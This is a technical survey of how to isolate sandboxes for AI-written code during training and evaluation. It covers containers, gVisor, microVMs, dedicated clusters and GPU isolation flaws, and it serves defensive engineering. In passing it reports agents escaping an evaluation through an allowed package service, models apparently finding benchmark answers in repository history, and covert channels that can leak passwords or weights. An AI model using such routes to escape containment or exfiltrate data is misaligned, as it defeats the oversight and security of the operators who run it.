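The effect of such changes on training is unclear. Yan and colleagues compared six pairs of runs, with one run in each pair combining the task check with reused grading sandboxes and tokens. Models from the combined runs solved an average of 2.33 percentage points fewer of the test tasks. The checks had removed three training tasks, but a small cap on the number of grading sandboxes had also made about half the gradings wait for a new sandbox. Because the changes were made together, their effects can't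 be separated, and with only six pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

### Limits on the number of sandboxes

Model-written code can't create sandboxes, but the software that manages it can create too many. When two training runs started at the same time, they made 132 requests in one second, compared with an average of 1.8. Each provider now creates at most 20 pods a second by default. There is no limit for all jobs combined, so several jobs can still overload the cluster's admission checks.

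When those checks stop responding, Amazon's cluster rejects new pods. This is safer, but it makes the cluster less available. In campaign C, about 40,000 of 453,000 attempts to start a session failed, and Yan and colleagues attribute 99.5% of those failures to admission services that the control plane couldn't reach.

Sandboxes can also outlive the request that created them. If a worker gave up after the control plane had accepted its request, the pod used to start anyway, and nothing used or deleted it. One stress test ended with at least 4,181 more pods than the job had places for. Such pods hold processors that other people could use and, without tokens, accept commands from anyone who can reach them. The provider now tracks every pod it requests until it has deleted that pod. If the training job itself disappears, Kubernetes removes any remaining pods.

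Workers can still bypass the size cap on the optional pool of ready-made sandboxes. If the pool returns certain errors, workers create pods directly, even when the pool has reached its cap. In the six-pair comparison, 4.3% of gradings used directly created pods, which in that version also had no token. Amazon has since made tokens standard.

### Why Sandman keeps the shared kernel

Yan and colleagues say they don't claim to protect against a malicious *co-tenant*, someone else with workloads on the same cluster. They tested only their own pods. Co-tenants are also at risk from the model-written code, since a kernel flaw could let it escape its sandbox into their work.

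They considered two stronger forms of isolation. One was to give each sandbox a microVM. Most of Amazon's cloud machines are already virtual, so this requires either *bare metal* (a whole physical server) or *nested virtualization* (a virtual machine inside another). InfoQ (2026) reported in March that AWS had made nested virtualization available on three recent machine families, where customers had previously needed bare metal. AWS charges nothing extra for it but, according to InfoQ, still recommends bare metal for performance-sensitive work. Three of the four machine families in Sandman's cluster are older than the supported ones.

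The fourth family did run microVMs in Amazon's own tests. CubeSandbox, a microVM system from Tencent Cloud, restored a saved sandbox there in 0.08 seconds, far faster than Sandman creates one. It was less reliable at large scale, and only 7,740 of 10,000 sandboxes were usable in one test. Yan and colleagues had turned off a readiness check that didn't work on their setup, and they acknowledge they may have configured the system poorly. The results suggest that using microVMs would require new machines and engineering work, but perhaps not much more time per sandbox.

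The other option was gVisor, which runs its own kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. Yan and colleagues rejected it because it only partly supports the packet filter that their outbound guard relies on. According to gVisor's documentation, the support is indeed partial, and is meant to cover what the container software Docker needs but not necessarily more. Yan and colleagues haven't measured how much gVisor would slow their sandboxes.

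Other operators use gVisor for the same purpose. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning, after more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers. This is Tencent's account of its own system, published on gVisor's website, but it is good evidence that gVisor can handle the volume. Amazon objects to gVisor's incomplete packet filter, which would matter much less if Amazon enforced the outbound rules outside the pod, for example with a network policy.

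The missing seccomp profile is harder to justify, because seccomp works with ordinary containers on any of these machines. In Amazon's comparison, the open-source system agent-sandbox ran software-engineering images with a default seccomp profile and without root. The commands it ran did nothing, so some real tasks might still fail under those settings. Running Sandman's check with reference patches under the same settings could show which ones.

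Code that escaped a Sandman pod would not have direct access to the weights, which are on other machines. But if it gained control of the node, it could read the files and credentials of every other pod there, remove the outbound guard, and request the node's own credentials from the metadata service.

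## Beam and Thomson: separate kernels, virtual machines and separate clusters

Amazon's sandboxes share a kernel with every other pod on their node, so one exploitable kernel flaw could expose all of those pods. An operator can reduce this risk by giving each sandbox its own kernel, as the AI company Reflection did for its open-weight model Beam, or by running the sandboxes on machines used for nothing else, as the information company Thomson Reuters did for its model Thomson.

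### One system call in an ordinary container

A program can calculate in its own memory without any help. To read a file, start another program or open a connection, it has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel. Suppose the billing researcher's model has written a database program, and the program reads 4,096 bytes from a test database. In an ordinary container this takes four steps:

1. The program puts the number of the `read` call and its arguments into the processor's registers and executes a special instruction.
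2. The processor switches from user mode, in which programs run, to kernel mode, which gives full control of the machine. It continues with the host kernel's code.
3. The host kernel finds the file, gets the bytes from memory or disk, and copies them to the program.
4. The processor returns to user mode, and the program carries on.

Linux *namespaces* (unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces) give the container a private view of files and the network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the code behind any one of them may be enough to take over the host. All the kernel code that the program can reach and the software that sets up the container therefore have to be free of exploitable bugs.

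In return, a program in a container can run at close to full speed with almost no loss of compatibility. The review *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that containers are this fast because their processes use the host kernel directly.

### System-call filters and user namespaces

Seccomp, which Sandman doesn't use, limits which system calls a program can make. Before each call, the kernel runs a small filter that can refuse it. The filter can read the call's number and the values in the registers, but not the memory that an address points to. When a program opens a file, the register holds only the address of the file's name, so the filter can't allow one file and refuse another.

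A strict filter also needs a list of the calls the program will make. The researcher could draw one up for short database programs, but this is much harder for an agent that may compile software, start a web server or install a tool nobody expected. In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk about the kind of sandbox he works on at OpenAI, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that a restrictive filter can block a legitimate tool and leave users waiting for the operator to revise the filter. Some calls are also very broad. For example, `ioctl` controls many kinds of device, so blocking it breaks ordinary programs, while allowing it exposes a lot of kernel code.

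With a user namespace, which Sandman also lacks, root in the container might be user 100,000 on the host. This limits the damage if the code reaches the host's files, but it does little against a kernel bug, because code that controls the kernel can give itself any identity. A user namespace can also expose more of the kernel, since root inside it can use some features that ordinary users can't.

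*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a light sandbox of this type. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, starts each model-written program in new namespaces with reduced privileges, a temporary file system and resource limits. The programs run on the training worker's own machine, and the worker's other tasks made repeated timings of the same code unstable, which is a serious drawback when the reward depends on how fast the code runs.

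### The same call under gVisor

gVisor's own kernel, the *Sentry*, is a new implementation of Linux's system calls in the programming language Go, and it runs in user mode. The database program's request now goes like this:

1. The program executes the same instruction as before.
2. gVisor intercepts the call. By default it uses seccomp for this, and the host kernel hands the call to the Sentry without carrying it out.
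3. The Sentry looks up the file in its own records. To get the bytes, it reads from a file that a helper process, the *Gofer*, has opened for it.
4. The Sentry gives the bytes to the program, which carries on.

The Sentry handles some system calls without making the corresponding call to the host. For example, when a program requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The Sentry may make only a few kinds of host call, and in the usual configuration it can't start programs or open network connections on the host. Because the Sentry is one known program, gVisor's developers can write a strict seccomp filter for it without knowing what the sandboxed code will do.

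Each intercepted call takes longer than a direct one, so programs that make many small calls slow down more than programs that mostly calculate. Programs also can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

### The same call in a microVM

Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine, while Kubernetes still treats it as a container. Kata uses a *virtual machine monitor*, the host program that creates a virtual machine and imitates its disk and network card. The monitor can be Firecracker, which AWS announced in 2018, or another such as Cloud Hypervisor.

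1. The program executes the instruction, and the processor switches to kernel mode inside the virtual machine. The machine's own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, receives the call.
2. If the guest kernel already has the bytes in memory, it returns them, and the host takes no part.
3. If not, the guest kernel's disk driver leaves a request in shared memory and signals the host. The processor leaves the virtual machine, which is called a *VM exit*.
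4. The monitor reads the bytes from a disk image on the host and puts them in the guest's memory, and the guest kernel passes them to the program.

| Request | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get own process number | Host kernel | Sentry alone | Guest kernel alone |
| Read from another process in the sandbox | Host kernel | Sentry, which may ask the host to make it wait | Guest kernel, usually alone |
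| Read a file that isn't in memory | Host kernel | Sentry, then host kernel | Guest kernel, then monitor, then host kernel |

Code that becomes root in a microVM, or takes over the guest kernel, still controls only that virtual machine. This holds only if the processor keeps guest and host separate and there are no exploitable bugs in KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, or in the monitor's code for emulating devices.

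Compatibility is very good because the guest runs a real Linux kernel. The main overheads are the time spent on VM exits and the memory each virtual machine holds. If a build uses 6 GiB and then frees it, the memory goes back to the guest kernel but not to the host. A driver in the guest has to return it to the host, and Bhardwaj notes that this depends on the guest's cooperation and doesn't happen immediately.

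### What the extra kernels cost

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured how long each system takes to start a complete container:

| System | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Docker (ordinary container) | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s |

The paper presents a rival product, Edera, so its comparisons deserve some caution. Even so, a microVM adds 1.3 to 1.9 seconds to startup. Yan and colleagues measured about the same delay for Sandman's two network guards, and it mattered little to training. An operator can shorten the wait by restoring a saved machine, as CubeSandbox does. Once running, all the systems except gVisor and Firecracker had very similar memory performance.

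*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested how much programs on the same machine slow one another down. One program allocated memory for 80 minutes, and from the tenth minute another memory-intensive program joined every ten minutes until seven had joined. The first program slowed down in an ordinary container and under gVisor because all the programs were waiting for the same locks in the host kernel. gVisor was also slower from the start because it translates memory addresses twice. In Firecracker, the first program was slow just after start-up, while the virtual machine was getting its memory from the host, but its speed then stayed steady however many programs joined.

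In the web server tests in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata handled fewer requests per second than the other container systems at almost every file size. The tests were part of a study of a security feature of Arm processors, so the result may not apply to typical cluster machines.

These figures can't be combined into one ranking. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* points out that a fair comparison needs identical hardware, equal processor and memory allocations and recorded software versions. The three studies differ in all of these. Their figures still suggest that a microVM adds a second or two at startup and uses some extra memory throughout, while gVisor starts quickly but adds overhead to each system call.

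### The argument for microVMs and the argument for gVisor

Bhardwaj advises people building agent sandboxes to start with microVMs and look at alternatives only if those fail. His main reason is that engineers can often fix a slow system later, but a company may never regain the trust it loses in a security breach. He also expects models to get better at finding and combining bugs, and gVisor's protection depends on attackers having to combine them. In his experience, teams tend to try containers, gVisor or a browser-style JavaScript sandbox first, then discover that their agents need a full Linux machine.

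He acknowledges that flaws in KVM or the monitor can still let code out of a microVM. The newer monitors reduce this risk by imitating few devices and by being written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. An operator can also confine each imitated device separately, so that the disk code has no network access.

gVisor's developers agree with part of this. Their introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation" and objects mainly to their cost. A virtual machine needs its own memory and a second full Linux kernel, while a gVisor sandbox takes memory from the host when it needs it and gives it back afterwards. gVisor also works on rented machines that don't support virtualization.

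gVisor's *Security Model* makes a stronger claim, that virtualization hardware doesn't by itself make a system more secure. The host code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a bug there is just as dangerous. The monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own. gVisor imitates no devices, so it has none of this code.

This is a good argument against older monitors such as QEMU, which supports many devices and is written in C, but it is weaker against Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor with confined devices. However, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system.

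The two designs also differ in what an attacker has to break first. An attacker with root in a microVM can normally change the guest kernel, so that kernel is hardly an obstacle and isolation depends almost entirely on KVM and the monitor. Root in a gVisor sandbox doesn't give an attacker that control over the Sentry. Nobody in this debate gives a count of exploitable flaws in each system, so the choice rests on judgement about which code is easier to get right. Bhardwaj's position seems safer for operators who can afford it, but the Sentry is a large improvement for those who can't.

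Neither kind of kernel controls what a permitted service does. The Stack reports that OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation two weeks after Bhardwaj's talk by using a package service they were allowed to access, rather than a weakness in the sandbox design.

### Beam: from gVisor to Kata for some tasks

Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam lasted about four weeks and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), generated more than 100 million rollouts, an average of over 40 a second. The sandboxes for these rollouts ran on more than 20 Kubernetes clusters, because one control plane couldn't create them fast enough. A gateway chooses a cluster for each request, and the cluster can still reject it.

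At first Reflection isolated every sandbox with gVisor. As it added more complicated tasks, a growing number ran into missing Linux features and subtle differences in behaviour, some of which were important outside benchmarks. Reflection moved these tasks to Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor, which it describes as nearly a drop-in replacement, and kept gVisor for the rest.

Many of the difficult tasks use several containers. The agent works in one, and the others run services, such as a database, that it may use but shouldn't modify. The sandbox therefore has to run Docker, which relies heavily on mounts, namespaces and network rules. Under gVisor, the Sentry has to reproduce all of these accurately. In an ordinary container, Docker usually needs privileged mode, which would remove most of the host's protection. In a microVM, Docker can have full privileges over the guest kernel and none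 over the host.

Fetching the extra containers' images from inside the sandbox would require a network connection and a registry credential. Reflection avoids both by having the node fetch the images and attach them to the sandbox as read-only storage.

Tan and colleagues reached a different conclusion at Tencent, where they ran the same test cases in ordinary containers and in gVisor, before and after fixing the problems they found. Four of their results show the pattern:

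| Test cases | Number | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

One bug made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Many failures came from a few repositories, so a single fix could repair hundreds of cases. Other tests failed because gVisor's different timing exposed mistakes in the tests.

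Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor barely reduces correctness. That is fair for the total, which combines gains on SWE-Gym with losses on Multi-SWE-RL. For training, however, the verdict on each task must be right, and two of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks still failed only under gVisor. Most of the other datasets consist of single-repository repairs, which rarely need several containers. Tencent's experience is therefore compatible with Reflection's. gVisor can handle ordinary coding tasks once the common problems are fixed, but it is less suited to tasks that need most of Linux's features.

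Using both systems gives Reflection two sets of software to keep secure, since a flaw in either would expose the nodes that use it. It also means the kernel a task gets depends on the features it needs, not on how dangerous its code might be.

Reflection enforces network rules separately from both systems, so the same rules apply to each. A component beside each sandbox receives its traffic, drops whatever the rules forbid, and opens new connections for the rest. It can redirect package requests to an internal copy. Permitted traffic then goes to a shared service that logs each request under the sandbox's identity, which Sandman lacks. To inspect encrypted connections, Reflection makes the sandboxes trust its own certificates, so programs that accept only a particular certificate don't work. Some traffic still reaches the internet, so the shared service is part of the trusted computing base.

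### Thomson: a cluster for model-written code

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with three clusters. The primary cluster holds the main copies of data and models and runs the evaluation software. A GPU cluster from a different supplier trains and runs the models. The third cluster only runs sandboxes for evaluations in which a model writes code. These sandboxes have no egress and no route to internal systems. The project had at most 368 GPUs and about three dozen technical staff, so a separate cluster is feasible for more than just the largest companies.

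Chen and colleagues say they wanted physically distinct environments rather than "policy alone". A policy protects a sandbox only while software applies it, and no software applied it to Amazon's six mislabeled pods. If someone makes the same mistake on a cluster that has no connection to the company's network, the sandbox still can't reach that network.

Operators who rely on policy have to keep checking it. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that a claim of containment requires a record that the control was active during the run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training system that does something similar. Each sandbox tries to contact the cloud's metadata service when it starts, and the attempt at the task fails if the service answers. The system enforces the rules in the network because a model can delete proxy settings from its own environment.

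Separate machines also remove risks that no network rule covers. Code that took over a node on Thomson's third cluster would find only other sandboxes there, and a stolen credential for that cluster's control plane would not work on the other two. Separate hardware prevents *side channels*, which are ways to learn or pass information through the timing or other physical effects of shared hardware, between the sandboxes and the training jobs. gVisor's developers say that gVisor doesn't stop these, and a virtual machine on a shared processor doesn't reliably stop them either.

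Chen and colleagues call the cluster air-gapped, which strictly means it has no network link, but it has a firewall and receives work from Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. It also sits beside the primary cluster, which a cloud provider hosts. The trusted computing base therefore still includes the firewall's settings and the provider's separation between customers' machines. Sandboxes from different evaluations share the cluster, so each still needs its own boundary to stop one from changing another's results.

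Reflection's sandboxes are also on separate clusters, but those clusters have controlled internet access. Under Thomson's stricter rule, tasks that need the internet can't run without changes, and the machines can't take on other work when there are no evaluations. But the rule makes scores easier to trust. *Arctic-SWE* reports that when Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, hid repositories' history from agents and limited their network access to package registries, its own model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of that drop may come from tasks that stopped working, but its size suggests that the model had been finding many of the answers in the history or online.

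### What still crosses the boundary

Even an isolated sandbox has to receive a task and return a result. In the billing researcher's database test, three kinds of material would pass into or out of the sandbox.

The task image, which contains the test database and the software to query it, goes into the sandbox cluster first. If she builds the image from her usual working directory, it may also contain her access tokens or the expected answers. It is safest for someone on the trusted side to check the image and copy it in, so that the sandbox cluster never needs to contact the company's registry.

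The prompt goes to the model on the GPU cluster, and only the model's commands need to enter the sandbox. But the model can copy anything from its prompt into a command, so a password in the prompt can end up in the sandbox.

Untrusted code produces the results that come back out. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system in which agents have root in a gVisor sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, including the program that runs their commands. The system therefore treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted, keeps the reference answers on an outside server, and brings in hidden tests only for grading. *Avalon-M1* also points out that a sandbox limits what a submitted file can do while it runs but not what the file contains. If the researcher's test returned its results as a pickle file, opening that file on the primary cluster could run the model's code there. Plain text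 with a maximum length would be much safer.

The output also goes back to the model, which may have other tools. If the researcher lets the model search the web during the same test, the model could read a customer's address in the sandbox and put it in a search query. The address would then leave the company even though the sandbox had no network connection.

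## The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw: isolation between jobs that use GPUs

Most of the sandboxes described so far run code that doesn't need a GPU. Jobs that need one, such as the billing researcher's fine-tuning, are harder to isolate. Highly privileged software has to connect the container to the GPU, the job sends requests to a large driver in the host's kernel, and other users' work may be running on the same chip. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the connecting software, NVIDIA Container Toolkit, that let a container take over its host.

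### How a container gets a GPU

A container can't use the host's GPUs by default, because its private view of the files leaves out the *device files* through which programs contact hardware. When the researcher's pod requests eight GPUs, this happens:

1. Kubernetes picks eight from a list supplied by a *device plugin*, a program that reports which GPUs the node has.
2. The node's container software prepares the container and starts the toolkit's *hooks*, short programs that run on the host, with the host's privileges, before the researcher's own code does.
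3. The toolkit makes the device files visible inside the container and adds NVIDIA's driver libraries from the host. These libraries have to work with the driver in the host's kernel, so an image can't simply bring its own.
4. Her script starts. PyTorch calls the driver library, which opens a device file and sends requests to the kernel driver through the system call `ioctl`.
5. The driver reserves GPU memory and gives the process a queue for its work. From then on, the script can put most of its calculations in the queue without making a system call.

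In step 5 the driver also writes the GPU's *page tables*, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that the driver relies on these tables to prevent one process from accessing another's GPU memory.

All containers on a node share the same GPU driver, which runs with full kernel privileges. A seccomp filter does little to protect the driver, because it can't inspect the data an `ioctl` call points to or the work queued for the GPU.

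### The flaw and who was exposed

One of the toolkit's hooks accepted *environment variables* from the container image. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and some affect which code it loads. Someone who prepared an image could therefore run their own code inside the hook, with full control of the host. Security researchers call this kind of mistake an untrusted search path. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

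Cloud services that run customers' own container images on shared GPU machines were the most exposed. A malicious customer could have read or changed the data and models of everyone else on the machine, even if the machine was not reachable from the internet. A company's private cluster was also at risk if a researcher ran a public image that somebody had tampered with.

The malicious image didn't need privileged mode, host files or anything else on DGX Cloud Create's list of blocked features, so a job that used it could have passed all of those checks. A rule allowing only approved images would have helped more.

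The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though it affected versions before 1.17.5 only in one mode. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the hook. Many Kubernetes clusters install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator. An alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version of the GPU Operator. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, but its instructions for installing the fixed toolkit separately are for users of earlier versions, so the alert is probably right.

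CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the flaw on 18 July 2025 (GCVE, 2025). That was only a day after Wiz published its account, so the assessment is little evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

Wiz had reported a similar host takeover through the toolkit in 2024. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes another flaw, in which something could change after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. A crafted image could exploit this to gain access to the host's files. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* lists a flaw in a different hook that let a crafted image tamper with data.

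After four such flaws in about a year, an operator should probably expect another. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and handles images that strangers may have made, so a small mistake in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier around each customer, such as a virtual machine. If the toolkit runs inside the virtual machine, a flaw like this one gives an attacker control of the guest but not the host.

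### Why gVisor needs a list of driver calls

gVisor's Sentry can carry out a file request itself, but it can't replace NVIDIA's driver. A component called nvproxy instead passes the sandboxed program's driver calls to the real driver on the host. It has a list of calls that it recognises, and it refuses all others.

nvproxy also needs the layout of the data passed with each call on the list, because the data may contain addresses and file numbers that are valid only inside the sandbox. Suppose one driver version takes 40 bytes with a certain call and the next version takes 48. If nvproxy copied only 40, the new driver would read eight bytes of unrelated data. NVIDIA can change these layouts freely, because it releases its driver libraries and kernel driver together and programs normally use only the libraries.

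gVisor's developers therefore have to update the list for new driver versions, and nvproxy supports only versions they have added. An operator who needs a new driver, either for a new model of GPU or to fix a security flaw, may have to wait for them.

The calls on the list still go to the host's driver, so a job could exploit a bug in the code that handles any of them. gVisor protects the rest of the host's kernel from a GPU job about as well as from any other job, but it protects the driver only by reducing how much of it the job can reach.

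### Four ways to assign a GPU

The simplest way to share a GPU is *time-slicing*, in which programs take turns. An administrator can make one GPU appear to Kubernetes as four, so four pods can each get one. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, the pods have no memory or fault isolation from one another. Each process still has its own address space, as NVIDIA's *Concepts* explains, so a program can't normally read its neighbour's memory just by choosing an address. But nothing reserves a quarter of the memory for each pod, so one job can use it all. A pod that requests two shares isn't guaranteed twice the computing time either.

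*Multi-Process Service* (MPS) lets programs run on the GPU at the same time, which helps when none of them is large enough to fill it. The programs have separate address spaces but share memory bandwidth and caches. An administrator can limit the share of the GPU's processors that each program uses, but this doesn't reserve that share for the program.

Faults are the bigger problem. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example with three GPUs:

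| Program | GPUs it uses | After program A causes a fatal fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | has to exit |
| B | 0 and 1 | has to exit |
| C | 1 | has to exit |
| D | 2 | carries on |

Program C has to exit even though it shares no GPU with A, because B connects the two. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) notes that protecting programs from this requires backup copies, which can double the GPU resources they use. By default, MPS also makes users wait for one another. It has a mode that serves several users at once, but this mode drops the isolation between them, according to NVIDIA's documentation. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes MPS as unsuitable for sharing among several users because of its handling of faults alone, and that seems right for a cluster where the users don't trust one another.

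*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides the chip into up to seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG, each partition has its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and paths between them. A fault in one partition doesn't stop the others, and a program that saturates the memory in its partition doesn't slow the memory in the others.

The partitions come only in certain sizes. An A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory has eight memory slices and seven processor slices. Dividing it into seven of the smallest partitions, with 5 gigabytes each, leaves 5 gigabytes unused. The billing researcher's model takes up 16 gigabytes just to load, so even answering questions with it needs a 20-gigabyte partition, and the GPU has room for two of those. An administrator can resize a partition only when it's idle.

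MIG partitions still share some parts of the machine. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) lists the PCIe connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine as shared, and reports contention in the TLB, a cache of recent address translations. Containers on different partitions also share the host's driver.

The strongest of the four is to assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The guest then runs its own copy of the driver, so a bug in that driver exposes the guest's kernel instead of the host's. The host uses an *IOMMU*, hardware that limits which memory a device can access, to restrict the GPU to the guest's memory. The operator still has to clear and reset the GPU before the next customer gets it, and rely on the GPU's firmware, which a previous customer might have attacked.

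| Method | Memory | Bandwidth | Faults | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | separate addresses, shared capacity | shared | not isolated | shared |
| MPS | separate addresses, optional limits | shared | can stop every program on the GPU | shared |
| MIG with containers | separate partitions | separate, except PCIe | isolated | shared |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | no other user | no other user of the GPU's memory | isolated | separate copy in each guest |

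Better isolation doesn't always reduce speed. In a speech test described in NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, an A100 handled about 1.00 request a second with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing, which isolates jobs less. NVIDIA was testing its own hardware with small models that fit in a partition, so the result doesn't apply to training a large model.

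Giving a whole GPU to each agent that writes GPU code is expensive, because the agents spend most of their time doing other things. In *Metal Sandbox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded one such agent using an Apple computer's GPU for 44 seconds in 31.6 minutes, or 2.3% of the time. Their system lets several agents share a machine and queues the commands meant to use the GPU, so that only one runs at a time. The queue is designed to keep timings accurate, and it relies on an administrator's list of commands rather than detecting actual GPU use. To use it as a security limit, an operator would need to enforce the turns and clear the GPU's memory between them.

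### Leftover memory and LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear their *local memory*, a small, fast memory close to the processors, between one program and the next. On an AMD graphics card, Sorensen and Khlaaf used the leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

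NVIDIA's GPUs weren't affected. Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips at the time, but some of its older devices were still vulnerable when the flaw became public. Qualcomm fixed some devices with new firmware, and Imagination changed its driver software. AMD planned a mode that an administrator would have to turn on.

Clearing memory between programs completely solves this kind of problem if the manufacturer or operator does it. More recent attacks exploit hardware that programs share while running at the same time, and are harder to prevent.

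### Signals between MIG partitions

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two ways for information to pass between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines an Arm processor with a GPU. The two programs involved each ran in their own container, on their own partition, with ordinary user privileges.

The GH200's GPU can read the main processor's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory to speed up access. The chip has only 256 of these counters, and all the partitions share them. If one program reads many regions, it displaces another program's counters, and the other program can detect that its data moves later than it should.

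Two cooperating programs can use this as a *covert channel*, a way to communicate that the operator didn't intend. It carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors. The second channel uses delays in the shared driver and carried 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but worked in only about half the runs.

At 8,500 bits per second, copying the billing researcher's 16-gigabyte model would take nearly six months, but copying a 39-byte password, the amount that fit into one invented package name, would take less than 0.05 seconds. The receiving job would also need a way to get the password out of the cluster.

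A program can also use the driver's delays to spy on a neighbour that isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 20 language models another partition was running, with up to 94% accuracy. The accuracy was 72% when they trained it on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, compared with 5% for random guessing. For one small model, they estimated the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6. That test assumed the model handled one request at a time, and services that handle many requests together would probably be harder to measure.

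The spying program could also recognise work that didn't use the GPU. It told 25 standard CPU benchmarks apart with up to 89% accuracy, because the driver sometimes has to wait for the CPU's memory operations.

NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, since the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share *NVLink*, the company's fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't need the victim and the attacker to share NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, and nobody used it to read a neighbour's weights or prompts. But the covert channel is a problem for an operator who wants to stop a job from sending out even a password, and MIG was supposed to separate jobs in hardware.

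Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each partition its own counters, which would need new hardware, and separating the driver's work by partition. NVIDIA's vGPU software already gives each virtual machine its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors. Defences that monitor the GPU's performance counters would probably miss the attack, because MIG keeps those counters separate for each partition.

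### Changing page tables with Rowhammer

Lin and colleagues showed that a GPU program can sometimes bypass the page tables. They used *Rowhammer*, an effect in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in a neighbouring row. An ordinary program used this effect to change bits in a page table and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then copy another user's encryption keys and language model weights. It could also reduce the accuracy of image or language models from as much as 80% to zero by altering the code of a mathematics library in GPU memory.

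The attack then gave the program full control of the host, even though the host's IOMMU was on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory. The program used the GPU to change data there, and the driver used that data without checking it properly, which led to further writes elsewhere in the kernel. This part of the attack matters even when nobody else is using the GPU.

Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, with *error-correcting code* (ECC) turned off. ECC repairs changed bits, but it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. They found two cloud providers that rented out this type of GPU with ECC off by default. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM. No one had demonstrated Rowhammer on HBM when they wrote. They didn't test MIG.

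An operator with GDDR6 cards should turn ECC on, but that may not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention a later attack, GPUThor, that produces usable bit flips even with ECC on.

### Leaks between whole GPUs

Giving each user a whole GPU removes the shared counters and caches, but the GPUs in one machine may still share NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) measured how traffic on these links affects other users. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs could exchange more than 70,000 bits a second with an error rate of 4.78%. Sending 16 gigabytes at that speed would take about three weeks.

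On Google Cloud, they could also tell from one virtual machine which 3D character another was rendering in the program Blender, with F1 scores above 88% (a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications). They suggest defences such as restricting access to the counters that report link traffic and making the GPU's clock less precise. An operator can avoid the problem by giving one user all the GPUs that share these links, which is easy for the billing job because it uses all eight GPUs on each node.

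### Why training across nodes is harder to isolate

The billing job's two nodes have to combine their gradients at every step. If the researcher trains all 8 billion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, that is 16 gigabytes of gradients per step. Sending this much data through the kernel would use a lot of processor time and slow the training down, so training clusters use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which network cards read and write memory on other machines directly:

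1. The training library registers a block of GPU memory with the network card's driver and gets a key for it.
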